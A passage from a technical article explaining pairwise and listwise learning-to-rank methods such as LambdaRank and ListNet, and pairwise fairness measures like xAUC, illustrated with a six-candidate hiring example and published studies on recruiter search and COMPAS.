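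The cancellation also helps by removing most of the effect of some recruiters being more generous than others, because a pairwise loss compares only people whom the same recruiter saw for the same job.

### LambdaRank: weighting each pair by what it does to NDCG

RankNet counts a mistake at the bottom of a list as heavily as one at the top. Burges and colleagues illustrate the problem with two relevant results among many, one in first place and the other in last. In a list of 100 candidates, two of them qualified, that order has 98 wrong pairs. Moving the two qualified people to ranks 2 and 3 leaves only two wrong pairs but puts an unqualified person first.

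NDCG is slightly higher for the original order, at 0.705 against 0.693. That scoring suits web search, where the first result matters most, but it suits a recruiter who reads 20 CVs poorly, because the original order puts one of the two qualified people at rank 100. The argument for weighting the top ranks so heavily comes from search engines and is weaker in hiring.

LambdaRank makes RankNet follow NDCG. Training needs only the slope of the loss, which is the amount by which it should raise or lower each score. For a RankNet pair, the slope pushes the better candidate up and the worse one down by the same amount:

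push = 1 / (1 + e^d)

LambdaRank multiplies that push by the change in NDCG that would result from swapping the two candidates and leaving everyone else in place:

push = |ΔNDCG| × 1 / (1 + e^d)

With labels of 0 and 1, the change in NDCG is the difference between the two ranks' discounted values, divided by the ideal DCG:

|ΔNDCG| = |1/log₂(1 + rank₁) − 1/log₂(1 + rank₂)| / ideal DCG

The training procedure sorts the candidates by their current scores, computes the push for each pair, adds up the pushes on each candidate, adjusts the model and sorts again. NDCG has no useful slope, but the procedure doesn't need one because it computes the pushes after sorting.

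Burges and colleagues found the rule by experiment. They tried ten ways of setting the pushes, and this one worked best on their web-search data. *The LambdaLoss Framework for Ranking Metric Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2018) later showed that LambdaRank minimises a well-defined loss, which is a rather coarse upper bound on the shortfall in NDCG. The paper also introduced a tighter bound, which beat LambdaRank's in one software library. In another library, the tighter bound fitted the training data too closely and did slightly worse on two of three test sets, so matching NDCG more exactly in training does not guarantee a better ranking for new queries.

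### Which mistakes get corrected

In the six-candidate example, the only pair in the wrong order is A3 above B2, at ranks 4 and 5. Swapping them would change NDCG by (0.431 − 0.387) / 2.562 = 0.017. The RankNet push is 0.525, so the LambdaRank push is 0.525 × 0.017, or about 0.009.

A1 and B3, at ranks 1 and 6, are already in the right order. Swapping them would change NDCG by (1 − 0.356) / 2.562 = 0.251. Multiplying this by the RankNet push of 0.378 gives a LambdaRank push of about 0.095. The correction for the list's one error, which harms a B, is about a tenth as strong as this push.

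Adding up the pushes on each candidate shows who gains:

| Rank | Candidate | Label | Total RankNet push | Total LambdaRank push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 | 1 | +0.80 | +0.189 |
| 2 | A2 | 1 | +0.85 | +0.078 |
| 3 | B1 | 1 | +0.90 | +0.037 |
| 4 | A3 | 0 | −1.88 | −0.152 |
| 5 | B2 | 1 | +1.00 | +0.015 |
| 6 | B3 | 0 | −1.68 | −0.167 |

RankNet gives B2 the strongest upward push of any candidate. LambdaRank gives B2 the weakest push of the four qualified candidates and gives A1, who is already first, a push 13 times as strong.

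In total, RankNet pushes group B up by 0.22 and group A down by the same amount, while LambdaRank pushes B down by 0.12 and A up. If the model is a weighted sum of features and one feature marks members of group B, such as attendance at a women's college, the next training step would raise that feature's weight under RankNet and lower it under LambdaRank.

However, A3 gets a strong push down, mostly from the pair with A1, so A3 and B2 would soon swap places if each score could move independently. The tenfold gap also depends on the scores being close together. If they were ten times as far apart (9, 8, 7 and so on), the push on the wrongly ordered pair would be 0.0125, the largest of the eight, and the push between A1 and B3 would fall to 0.0017. Scores tend to be close together early in training and spread out later, so wrongly ordered pairs get a larger share of the push as training goes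 on.

The weight on position doesn't fade in the same way. An error of the same size at ranks 1 and 2 would have a weight of 0.144, over eight times that of the error at ranks 4 and 5. At ranks 50 and 51, the weight would be about 1/400 of the weight at ranks 1 and 2. If a model places one group lower, mistakes against its members tend to occur further down the ranking, where LambdaRank corrects them more slowly.

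This effect is stronger when training for NDCG@k. Wang, Li and colleagues adapt their losses to NDCG@k by leaving out every pair in which both candidates rank below position k. With k = 3 in the example, A3 and B2 would both rank below position 3, so their pair would have no effect on training.

### LambdaMART, and whether it is pairwise

LambdaMART applies the same pushes to boosted decision trees. The model's score is the sum of many small trees. Each new tree learns to predict the current total push on every candidate in every vacancy, so adding it moves the scores in those directions.

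LambdaMART chooses each split in a tree using data from many vacancies at once. As Burges notes, it can therefore choose splits that make the results worse for some queries as long as the total improves. In hiring, the vacancies with worse results could be the ones a smaller group mostly applies to, and an average NDCG would not reveal this.

A combination of LambdaMART models won the main track of a 2010 competition on Yahoo's search data, but *Yahoo! Learning to Rank Challenge Overview* (Chapelle and Chang, 2011) reports that the winners' accuracies differed very little. LambdaMART is still in everyday use. The documentation of XGBoost, a popular library for boosted trees, gives an objective based on it as the default for ranking.

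Developers can also replace NDCG with another measure. *LambdaRankIC* (2026) does this for financial prediction, where the target is a rank correlation. However, *Which Tricks Are Important for Learning to Rank?* (2022) points out that for an arbitrary measure, the loss is not guaranteed to be an upper bound on what the developer wants to minimise.

Experts disagree about whether these methods are pairwise or listwise. Chapelle and Chang class LambdaRank as pairwise because its loss is a sum over pairs, and *LambdaRankIC* still does so. In 2009, Liu listed it among the listwise methods that optimise a ranking measure directly, because each pair's weight depends on the ranks of both candidates, which depend on everyone's scores. If B1 moved to first place, the weights on A1's pairs would change even though A1's score had not. In a later textbook, Liu put LambdaRank in the pairwise chapter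 and questioned whether it optimises NDCG directly.

Two properties of LambdaRank matter more to an auditor than whether it is called pairwise or listwise. Its scores can all shift by a constant without affecting training, like RankNet's, but its corrections are concentrated at the top of the list, like those of many listwise methods.

### LinkedIn's test

In 2018, Ramanath and colleagues published the best-documented comparison of pointwise and pairwise training in recruiter search. They used two months of data from 2017, covering tens of thousands of recruiters and millions of recommended candidates. Both kinds of training used accepted messages as the label, and precision was calculated from acceptances within three days.

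The data came from a portion of traffic in which LinkedIn had randomly shuffled the top 100 results before showing them. Normally, candidates whom the old model ranked first get more messages because recruiters see them first, and the new model then learns to copy the old one. Shuffling reduces that effect within the top 100, but it doesn't help candidates who never reached the top 100 or correct biases in how recruiters judge the profiles they see.

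The researchers trained on roughly the first 70% of the period and tested on the rest. They compared neural networks of one to three layers with the boosted trees LinkedIn was already using, which they had trained pointwise with XGBoost. For the pairwise networks they chose the hinge loss, because it trained faster than the logistic loss and gave similar precision. The table shows the change in precision relative to the trees:

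| Model | Precision at 1 | Precision at 5 | Precision at 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, pointwise | −2.93% | −4.39% | −1.72% |
| One layer, pairwise | −0.16% | −1.36% | 0% |
| Three layers, pointwise | −0.31% | −1.67% | −0.19% |
| Three layers, pairwise | +5.32% | +2.82% | +1.72% |

The two three-layer networks give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in the loss. Pairwise training was better by 5.6 percentage points at rank 1, 4.5 at rank 5 and 1.9 at rank 25. LinkedIn shows 25 candidates per page, so the last figure is the closest to what a recruiter would notice. The table has no pairwise version of the older model, boosted trees, so we can't tell from it whether that model would have gained as much.

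Besides the comparison within one search, Ramanath and colleagues credit the pairwise loss's close relation to AUC. They say this makes the loss insensitive to the shortage of positive labels, which arises because few messages are accepted.

LinkedIn did not deploy the network. The researchers judged that a gain of 1.72% at rank 25 did not justify the engineering work and the slower searches. The published results combine all candidates, so readers cannot tell whether the extra accepted messages went to men or women. LinkedIn's later work on gender balance re-ranks candidates after scoring and does not depend on this choice of loss.

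### Recruiter search since 2018

LinkedIn added pairwise training to its boosted trees because searches for dentists were returning software engineers, according to KDnuggets' *How LinkedIn Uses Machine Learning in its Recruiter Recommendation Systems* (2020). The model favoured people who were looking for work. Comparing candidates within the same search addressed this, because willingness to change jobs helps little when the person is in the wrong profession.

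Newer systems use language models, often with a pairwise loss in one part. *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (Borisyuk, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2026) describes LinkedIn's current approach to search. According to a summary by Machine Learning at Scale, *LinkedIn Architecture for Production-Scale LLM Semantic Search*, the retrieval stage trains partly on a pairwise margin loss. A small model then ranks the results. It learned from two larger models, one that grades relevance and one that predicts clicks and similar actions. The system covers people search, which is a different product from the recruiter search in the 2018 test.

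Wang and colleagues at Indeed explain that training a neural ranker from scratch would take far more interaction data than a specialised, low-traffic recruitment platform collects. They instead fine-tune a small language model on Indeed's machine-generated grades and rank candidates by the expected grade. Unlike pairwise training, this pointwise method produces a score that an auditor can compare with a grade.

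Public research also has a severe shortage of recruiter data. In *Joint Modeling of Candidate and Recruiter Preferences for Fair Two-Sided Job Matching*, Rus, Mansoury and colleagues (2026) train job and candidate recommenders with BPR, a pairwise loss with the same logistic form as RankNet's. Their data, from the German job platform XING, contain about 340,000 interactions by candidates with jobs but only about 2,500 by recruiters with candidates. To train the candidate recommender, they therefore treat a candidate's interest in a job as the recruiter's interest in the candidate, a substitute that overlaps with the real recruiter data by 55%. In many of the resulting pairs, one person clicked on a job and the other did not, which is weak evidence about which of them a recruiter should call.

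## Measuring and enforcing fairness on pairs

Each training pair contains a better-labelled and a worse-labelled candidate, who may belong to the same group or to different groups. An auditor can sort the pairs by the group of the better-labelled candidate and the group of the worse-labelled one, then compute the accuracy for each combination to see which group's candidates the mistakes hurt. This check needs only labels and the order within each vacancy, so it works on any ranker, including pairwise ones whose scores have no fixed level.

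### The matrix of pair accuracies

Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues (2020), in *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression*, define the accuracy for two groups as the chance that the model orders a pair correctly, given the group of each candidate:

Acc(A > B) = P(x scores higher than x′ | x has the better label, x is in A, x′ is in B)

Both candidates must belong to the same vacancy. Two groups give four accuracies, and the two that mix the groups are the cross-group pair accuracies. The six-candidate example has eight pairs, two of each kind:

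| Better-labelled candidate | Worse-labelled candidate from A | Worse-labelled candidate from B |
|---|---|---|
| From A | 2 of 2 correct | 2 of 2 correct |
| From B | 1 of 2 correct | 2 of 2 correct |

The model makes no mistakes within either group. A qualified A always ranks above an unqualified B, but a qualified B ranks above an unqualified A only half the time, because A3 is above B2. The overall accuracy of 7 out of 8 does not show this difference. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) points out that NDCG has the same weakness, because a ranker can have a high average NDCG and still systematically demote one demographic version of the CVs.

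Narasimhan and colleagues turn the matrix into several tests:

- Pairwise equal opportunity requires all the accuracies to be equal, or to differ by no more than a tolerance such as 0.1. A narrower version applies only to the cross-group pairs.
- Within-group equal accuracy requires the model to order pairs of As as accurately as pairs of Bs.
- Pairwise statistical parity ignores the labels. If one member of each group is drawn at random, each should be equally likely to rank higher.

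The example passes only the within-group test. Its cross-group accuracies are 1 and 0.5, and an A ranks above a B in eight of the nine possible cross-group pairs.

With ten groups, the matrix has 100 accuracies, many of them based on only a handful of pairs. Narasimhan and colleagues therefore also offer a looser test, which measures how often each group's better-labelled candidates are ranked above worse-labelled candidates from any group. In the example, this rate is 100% for A and 75% for B.

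That average can hide which comparisons went wrong. *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a model ranks six items, three from each of two groups, and the user clicks the item ranked fourth. The clicked item wins two of its five comparisons, whichever items are above it. If two of the three items above it are from its own group, most of the error is within the group. If all three are from the other group, the model got every cross-group comparison wrong.

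### xAUC

Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, call the cross-group accuracy xAUC, and the difference between its two directions the xAUC disparity. With yes/no labels it is the same quantity as above, except that they pool everyone in a dataset instead of comparing people within one vacancy. They also show how the accuracies add up to the AUC, the overall share of correctly ordered pairs:

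AUC = Σ (share of the qualified who are in group g) × (share of the unqualified who are in group h) × Acc(g > h)

The sum runs over every combination of groups g and h. In the example, each group has half of the qualified and half of the unqualified candidates, so each accuracy has a weight of 1/4, and the AUC is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 1) / 4 = 0.875. All of the ranking loss of 0.125 comes from pairs in which an unqualified A ranks above a qualified B.

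The same failure has little effect on the AUC when the group is small. If Bs make up a tenth of both the qualified and the unqualified candidates, pairs of a qualified B and an unqualified A have a weight of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 in the AUC. A model could get all of those pairs wrong and still have an AUC of 0.91.

Kallus and Zhou trained a logistic regression on 70% of 6,167 records connected with COMPAS, a US tool that predicts reoffending, and tested it on the rest. The model was meant to rank people who did not reoffend above people who did. It did this about equally well within each group, with an AUC of 0.737 for Black people and 0.701 for white people, but there was a large gap across groups. It ranked a Black non-reoffender above a white reoffender only 60% of the time, and a white non-reoffender above a Black reoffender 81% of the time. The company behind COMPAS had cited equal within-group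 AUCs as evidence that the tool was fair.

Training on pairs did not help. RankBoost, an algorithm that learns to order pairs, gave cross-group accuracies of 0.599 and 0.827, almost the same as logistic regression. Its objective has no term for groups, so it does not favor one kind of correct pair over another.

The scores were also well calibrated for both groups, but calibration does not rule out a gap in cross-group accuracy. Beutel and colleagues prove this with an extreme case. Suppose that 70% of As and 50% of Bs are suitable, and that the model has no other information about the candidates. It scores every A 0.7 and every B 0.5, which is perfectly calibrated. Every suitable A then ranks above every unsuitable B, and no suitable B ranks above any unsuitable A, so the cross-group accuracy is 1 for As and 0 for Bs. The model would pass a calibration check and fail a pairwise one.

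A developer can close the gap after training by applying an increasing function to one group's scores, which preserves the order within that group. When Kallus and Zhou did this on the COMPAS data, the cross-group accuracies became 0.724 and 0.716, and the overall AUC fell from 0.743 to 0.730. They use the adjustment mainly to show how much the scores must be distorted to reach equality, and doubt that adjusting scores is always appropriate. *FairPOT* (2025) also targets the xAUC disparity. It uses optimal transport, a technique for moving one distribution of scores towards another, and balances reducing the disparity against losing AUC.

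### Building the test into training

Narasimhan and colleagues train for pair fairness in two ways. The constrained version maximises accuracy while limiting the gap between the cross-group accuracies to a small tolerance ε:

maximise AUC, subject to |Acc(A > B) − Acc(B > A)| ≤ ε

The worst-case version, which they call robust optimisation, raises whichever figure is lowest:

maximise the smallest of AUC, Acc(A > B) and Acc(B > A)

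Like NDCG, these accuracies are counts and have no useful slope, so training alternates between two kinds of update. The first adjusts the model's parameters, using a smooth hinge loss in place of the counts and giving each constraint a weight. The second adjusts the weights using the real counts, raising the weight of any constraint that the model currently violates. This is a min-max game, because the first update is meant to reduce the total loss and the second to increase it.

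In the six-candidate example, the gap of 0.5 would raise the weight on pairs of a qualified B and an unqualified A until moving B2 above A3 became worthwhile. LambdaRank, by contrast, gives that pair only a tenth of the push it gives A1 and B3.

The result is a small set of models, and the system draws one at random each time it ranks. The guarantee covers the average over these draws. In hiring, an applicant's rank can therefore depend on the draw, which an employer might find hard to explain.

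Beutel and colleagues add a penalty to the ordinary training loss instead:

L + |correlation between lead and group|

Each pair consists of an item the user clicked and one the user did not. The lead is the clicked item's score minus the other's, and the group variable records the clicked item's group. If the model gives bigger leads to one group's clicked items, the correlation between the lead and the group variable moves away from zero and the penalty grows.

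In the example, the leads are 0.5 and 0.4 when the qualified candidate is an A and the other is a B, and 0.1 and −0.1 when the qualified candidate is a B and the other is an A. The correlation is 0.94. Adding 0.225 to every B score would make the average leads equal and the correlation zero. The order would then be B1, A1, A2, B2, B3, A3, the same order that correcting each group's average score produced in the pointwise case.

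The penalty works with pointwise models, and it needs group membership only for the pairs used in training, which helps companies that know the group of only a few people. However, it equalises average leads, which does not guarantee equal accuracies. Narasimhan and colleagues also object that it has no setting for trading fairness against accuracy, and that with more than two groups a developer would have to tune the weight of each group's penalty by hand.

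### What the training methods achieved

Narasimhan and colleagues compared the methods on several datasets. Two of them are ranking tasks with a list of candidates for each query. The first is simulated, with 5,000 queries and 11 candidates for each, one of them relevant, and about a tenth of the candidates in the smaller group. The second comes from mailing lists of the World Wide Web Consortium and has 48 topics, each with 200 people to rank by expertise. The table gives the AUC on test data, with the gap between the two cross-group accuracies in brackets:

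| Method | Simulated candidates | Expert search, men and women |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness term | 0.92 (0.28) | 0.53 (0.96) |
| Constrained | 0.86 (0.01) | 0.54 (0.10) |
| Worst-case | 0.86 (0.02) | 0.54 (0.14) |
| Correlation penalty | 0.84 (0.04) | 0.55 (0.09) |
| Kallus and Zhou's adjustment after training | 0.91 (0.12) | 0.45 (0.65) |

Of these tasks, expert search is the closest to ranking applicants. Without a fairness term, the model ranked an expert woman above a non-expert man in 99% of pairs, but an expert man above a non-expert woman in only 3%. Gender was one of its inputs, and it used being a woman as a strong predictor of expertise. The fairness terms removed most of the gap and slightly raised the AUC, which the researchers attributed to less overfitting. But an AUC of 0.54 is close to guessing, so the fairer model is not much use. The remaining gap of 0.10 is also ten times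 the tolerance set in training. There were only 48 topics to divide between training, tuning and testing, so a constraint that holds on the training data may not hold on new topics.

A model that predicted the undergraduate grades of 27,234 law students shows the same pattern as the six-candidate example on a larger scale. Within each sex, it ordered about 65% of pairs correctly. In pairs of a woman and a man, it ordered 80% correctly when the woman had the better grades, but only 49% when the man did. Training with the constraint changed these figures to 67% and 65%, and the squared error rose only from 0.142 to 0.143. The base model was an ordinary pointwise regression, so a developer does not need a pairwise ranker to train for pair fairness.

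Requiring equal accuracies can make things worse for people it was not meant to affect. In the six-candidate example, moving B3 up to second place, above A2, would also equalise the cross-group accuracies, at 1/2 each, but would cut the number of correct pairs from seven to four. The AUC term makes such solutions less likely but does not rule them out. When Narasimhan and colleagues constrained both the cross-group and the within-group accuracies on the simulated data, all four accuracies were between 0.74 and 0.80. Without constraints, three had been between 0.89 and 0.98 and the fourth had been 0.71. Worst-case training raised all four to between 0.88 and 0.94 and gave an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.75 for the constrained model.

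For an employer who wants to help the worse-placed group, the worst-case objective looks like the better default, though it does not guarantee equality. On a dataset of searches for businesses, it raised accuracy for chains from 0.77 to 0.80 and for other businesses from 0.71 to 0.73, leaving a gap of 0.07. The constrained model almost closed the gap by lowering accuracy for chains to about 0.72.

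### A live system and randomised pairs

Beutel and colleagues tested their penalty in a large recommender system already serving users. They compared a sensitive subgroup, about 0.2% of all items, with all the other items.

Users click more on items near the top, so clicks alone would have given a biased test. For a small share of requests, the researchers therefore picked two random items that the retrieval stage had judged relevant and showed them in random order in positions two and three. If the user clicked on one of them, the pair entered the dataset. The researchers used half of the data for the penalty in training and the other half for evaluation.

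They also recorded how much the user engaged with the item after clicking, and compared pairs at the same level of engagement so that the test would not reward clickbait. In hiring, the equivalent of engagement would be what happened after a recruiter made contact, such as a reply or an interview.

The table shows how much higher the pair accuracy was for other items than for the subgroup's items:

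| Pairs | Before | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| All | 8.3% | 2.5% |
| Within the same group | 14.9% | 16.7% |
| Across groups | 35.6% | 2.6% |

The penalty targeted only cross-group pairs, so the small change within groups is unsurprising. Part of the within-group gap arose because the subgroup's items were so similar that they were hard to tell apart. After removing near-duplicates, the researchers found no meaningful difference. The large cross-group gap meant that the subgroup's items tended to rank below others even when they were what the user wanted. Most live experiments with the penalty showed no change in overall engagement, but a subgroup of 0.2% could hardly have changed that figure much.

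The change worsened calibration. Before it, the system ranked the subgroup's items above others about as often as users preferred them. Afterwards, it ranked them higher more often than users clicked on them. Beutel and colleagues consider this acceptable in exchange for reaching the users who do want those items. LinkedIn, which treats calibration as its default definition of fairness, would count the same change as a departure from equal treatment.

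A recruiter search could use the same experimental design, which would disturb the list less than LinkedIn's shuffling of the top 100 results because it changes only two positions. As with LinkedIn's method, an auditor could not use it to learn about people whom the retrieval stage left out.

### A list that passes on pairs and fails on exposure

Suppose a developer fixes the one mistake in the six-candidate example by moving B2 above A3, so that the order becomes A1, A2, B1, B2, A3, B3. All four pair accuracies are then 1, so the list satisfies every version of pairwise equal opportunity, and its NDCG is also 1.

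But the top two are still both As, and the exposure ratio rises only from 0.60 to 0.64. Among qualified candidates, it rises from 0.54 to 0.57.

The pair tests miss this because they skip pairs with equal labels. The qualified A ranks above the qualified B in all four such pairs, but none of the four accuracies includes these pairs. Beutel and colleagues prove that under pair fairness, clicked items from both groups have the same average position, but their proof assumes that every other item on the list is unclicked. The result no longer holds when a vacancy has several qualified people. Here the qualified As have an average rank of 1.5 and the qualified Bs 3.5. *Estimation of Fair Ranking Metrics with Incomplete Judgments* (2021) describes pairwise fairness as related to exposure but not a direct measure of it.

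*Learning Fair Scoring Functions* (Vogel, Bellet and Clémençon, 2020) breaks AUC-based fairness measures down into five elementary comparisons, two of which compare people with the same label across groups. Only one of the published measures it analyses gives either of those two any weight. An auditor can easily add the comparison for qualified candidates by pairing them across groups and checking whether each group's candidates come first in about half of the pairs.

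The objection is that A1 and A2 may be better than B1 and B2. We cannot tell from yes/no labels whether they are. With five grades, as at Indeed, some of these tied pairs would have a correct order, and the ordinary matrix would cover them.

Vogel and colleagues also show that two groups can have equal accuracies but different error rates at the cut-off that matters. In their lending example, creditworthy people in both groups are equally likely to score above a bad borrower. But at a strict cut-off of 0.85, the bank rejects 30% of creditworthy people in one group and 60% in the other. The accuracy averages over the whole range of scores, so a gap at the top can cancel an opposite gap further down.

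They propose constraints at chosen points of the score distribution, for instance within its top quarter. On a dataset of US incomes, a model without constraints was much more likely to rank a low-earning man above a high-earning woman than a low-earning woman above a high-earning man. Equalising the cross-group accuracies corrected this imbalance on average but introduced a small bias against men among the top scores. The constraints at chosen points made the groups' score distributions nearly equal throughout the top quarter, but reduced AUC more noticeably. This guarantee is more relevant to a recruiter who reads only the top of a list, though it would have to hold within each vacancy and not only across a pooled population.

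Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness Through Regularization for Learning to Rank*, treat comparing two items as a stand-in for the real decision of whether to return an item. Their version of equal opportunity is met when relevant items from each group are equally likely to be returned. A shortlist of the top two from the corrected list includes all of the qualified As and none of the qualified Bs.

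### When pairs and exposure agree

Pairwise statistical parity does detect the disparity in the corrected list, because an A still ranks above a B in seven of the nine cross-group pairs. In *Measuring Group Advantage*, Kuhlman, Gerych and Rundensteiner (2021) prove that this measure, a measure of exposure and several measures of representation in the top k all reach their fairest value at the same point, so removing the disparity on one removes it on the others. The proof assumes that members of a group become steadily less likely, or steadily more likely, to appear as one moves down the list.

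Real lists do not always satisfy this assumption. The researchers tested it on 15 weeks of rankings of American football quarterbacks by about 90 experts, with the players' conferences as the groups, and found it plausible for ten of the weeks. A list such as A1, B1, B2, A2, B3, A3 violates it. Group B's candidate ranks higher in five of the nine cross-group pairs, but group A gets more exposure per candidate (0.60 against 0.51) because it holds first place.

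When a small minority is ranked at the very bottom, the pair measure gives its worst possible score, while most of the other measures gave scores of around 0.5 in simulations where the minority made up 20% of candidates. Kuhlman and colleagues therefore recommend the pair measure for audits, especially when the group at risk is a minority.

An auditor can also check where in the ranking the errors occur. In *FARE*, Kuhlman, VanValkenburg and Rundensteiner (2019) compute pair errors for each group inside a window that slides down the ranking. They do this because errors near the bottom matter too, for instance in college rankings that affect funding. In hiring, the windows near the top would matter most.

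### Labels that are less reliable across groups

Narasimhan and colleagues observe that labels are sometimes less consistent for pairs from different groups than for pairs from the same group. Their example is a video site where sports fans rate sports videos and cooking fans rate cooking shows, so few people can compare the two well. They suggest constraining within-group accuracy separately from cross-group accuracy, or constraining only within-group accuracy if people don't trust the cross-group labels. A recruiter who knows one country's universities much better than another's would produce labels with the same problem.

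This advice is risky in hiring because discrimination is likely to show up in comparisons between groups. In the six-candidate example, the only disparity is in a cross-group pair, so a developer who dropped those pairs as unreliable would miss it.

Biased labels can hide evidence of unfairness even if the auditor keeps every pair. If B2's label is wrongly set to 0, all four accuracies for the original ranking are 1. Pairwise statistical parity does not use labels, so it still shows As ahead of Bs in eight of nine pairs.

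In *Fair Pairs*, Ahnert, Ferrara and Wagner (2024) study the case where people's pairwise judgements are biased. They assume that skill does not depend on group but that judges perceive one group as weaker, and they test whether various algorithms can recover the true ranking. Their error measure counts the wrongly ordered pairs that involve each group, weighted by the squared difference in true skill. They report it alongside exposure.

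Comparing the disadvantaged group's members more often did not reliably help. With RankCentrality, a common algorithm, it pushed them towards the two ends of the ranking. Fairness-Aware PageRank, which divides importance equally between the groups, reduced the bias and improved overall accuracy, but made more errors within groups. This correction depends on the assumption that the groups are equally skilled, which cannot be confirmed from the comparisons.

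### Small groups and uncertain membership

Pair counts make a dataset look larger than it is. One qualified B on a list with 80 unqualified As produces 80 pairs, but they all depend on that B's score. In the six-candidate example, the only two pairs of a qualified B and an unqualified A both involve A3. If A3 had scored 0.45 instead of 0.60, the gap of 0.5 would have disappeared.

Kallus and Zhou's results show why dataset size matters. On the COMPAS data, the gap between the cross-group accuracies was 0.21, about seven times its standard error if the two estimates are treated as independent. On a German credit dataset of 1,000 people, the accuracies were 0.71 for people under 25 and 0.80 for older people. This gap of 0.09 is only about 1.6 standard errors, too small to conclude much from.

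Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that auditors should stop comparing single figures with fixed thresholds and instead use a standard significance test for large groups and a Bayesian estimate for small ones. His method also gives the smallest disparity that an audit could detect at each group size, so an audit that finds no disparity cannot rule out smaller ones. The thesis also develops pairwise rankers that can abstain from a limited share of comparisons when they are uncertain.

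Uncertain group labels are another source of error, and each pair depends on two of them. If 90% of the labels are right and the errors are independent, both labels are right in only 81% of pairs. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) notes that earlier remedies for noisy group labels were designed for classifiers and do not carry over directly to pairwise ranking. The paper trains models to keep AUC gaps small despite the noise and tests them on socioeconomic data and deepfake detection. Companies that infer race from surnames and locations, as LinkedIn does, would face the same problem if they audited on pairs.

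Tied scores are another complication because a tied pair has no winner, and ties are common when a model assigns only a few whole-number grades. *A Post-Processing Approach to Fairness in Tie-Aware Rankings* (2026) uses pairwise statistical parity as its starting measure for correcting such lists after scoring.

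## Listwise learning: training on the whole list

In listwise learning, each training example is a vacancy with all its candidates and their labels. *Learning to Rank* (Cao, Qin and colleagues, 2007) proposed the approach because pairwise training ignores that a ranker has to predict a list. The loss compares all the scores with all the labels at once. Some losses turn the scores into probabilities of orderings and train the model to make good orderings likely. Others smooth NDCG so that it has a usable slope.

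### Probabilities of orderings

The Plackett-Luce model fills the positions from the top. At each position, a candidate's chance of coming next depends on their score s and the scores of everyone not yet placed:

P(i comes next) = e^(sᵢ) / Σ e^(sⱼ), over the candidates j still to be placed

The probability of a whole ordering is the product of these chances. In the six-candidate example, A1 comes first with probability 0.211, and A2 then comes second with probability 0.242. Multiplying down the list gives the model's ranking a probability of 0.0028, only about twice the 1/720 it would have if all scores were equal. Larger gaps between scores concentrate the probability. If the scores were ten times as far apart, A1 would come first with probability 0.634.

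*Listwise Approach to Learning to Rank* (Xia, Liu and colleagues, 2008) introduces ListMLE, which uses this model directly. Its loss is the negative log probability of the correct ordering. The computation grows in proportion to the number of candidates, n.

Hiring labels rarely give a single correct ordering. With four qualified and two unqualified people, 48 orderings are equally correct, and Xia and colleagues pick one at random in such cases. The loss would be 5.92 if they drew A1, A2, B1, B2, A3, B3, and 6.49 if they drew B2, B1, A2, A1, B3, A3. Random choices average out over many vacancies, but a developer who broke ties by the order stored in the logs would train the model to copy the old ranker, including any tendency to place As above equally qualified Bs.

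### ListNet and the chance of coming first

ListNet, the method of Cao and colleagues, derives one distribution from the scores and another from the labels, and trains the model to bring them together. Doing this for whole orderings is impractical, because six candidates have 720 orderings and 20 have more than two quintillion. ListNet therefore uses only each candidate's chance of coming first, the top-one probability:

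P(i) = e^(sᵢ) / Σ e^(sⱼ), over all n candidates

The same formula applied to the labels gives the target, and the loss is the cross-entropy between the two:

L = −Σ P_label(i) · log P_score(i)

The cost is again proportional to n. The push on each score is the target minus the current probability:

| Candidate | Label | Top-one probability | Target | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 0.211 | 0.211 | 0.000 |
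| A2 | 1 | 0.191 | 0.211 | +0.020 |
| B1 | 1 | 0.173 | 0.211 | +0.038 |
| A3 | 0 | 0.156 | 0.078 | −0.079 |
| B2 | 1 | 0.141 | 0.211 | +0.070 |
| B3 | 0 | 0.128 | 0.078 | −0.050 |

B2 gets the strongest push up, as under RankNet, and group B as a whole moves up by 0.058. All four qualified candidates have the same target, so ListNet draws their scores together, whereas pairwise losses skip pairs with equal labels.

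Xia and colleagues criticise ListNet for penalising correct rankings in which the model is very confident. For example, if the targets imply a score gap of exactly 1 between a qualified and an unqualified candidate, scoring the qualified candidate 3 points higher gives a loss of 0.86. Scoring them 0.5 points lower gives a smaller loss, 0.84, even though that ranking is wrong. In their tests on a small dataset of 106 medical search queries, ListMLE ranked better than ListNet.

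A common variant, the softmax loss, divides the target equally among the candidates with label 1 and gives the others 0. According to *NDCG-Consistent Softmax Approximation with Accelerated Convergence*, the loss gives a lower bound on NDCG, and minimising the loss leads to the best order for DCG, given enough data and a flexible enough model. The bound can be very low. In the six-candidate example, the softmax loss of 1.73 guarantees an NDCG of at least 0.18, but even the worst ordering of that list scores 0.65. *Is Softmax Loss All You Need?* (2026) notes that for some other ranking measures, such as average precision, no convex loss (one where any local minimum is also a global minimum) can guarantee that minimising it leads to the best order, even with enough data and a flexible enough model.

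### Smoothing NDCG

The second route starts from the fact that a candidate's rank is a count. It equals 1 plus the number of people with higher scores. ApproxNDCG, a method from 2010, replaces each yes/no comparison in that count with a logistic curve σ:

smoothed rank of i = 1 + Σ σ(β(sⱼ − sᵢ)), over the other candidates j

Putting the smoothed ranks into the NDCG formula gives a measure with a slope everywhere. The constant β sets how sharp the comparisons are. With β = 10, the six candidates get these values:

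| Candidate | Label | Rank | Smoothed rank | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 1 | 1.46 | +0.341 |
| A2 | 1 | 2 | 2.18 | +0.014 |
| B1 | 1 | 3 | 3.05 | −0.061 |
| A3 | 0 | 4 | 3.95 | −0.225 |
| B2 | 1 | 5 | 4.82 | −0.004 |
| B3 | 0 | 6 | 5.54 | −0.065 |

The smoothed NDCG is 0.88, compared with a true value of 0.983. Raising β to 100 makes the ranks almost exact, but it makes the slope between neighbouring candidates more than 400 times smaller, so training nearly stops.

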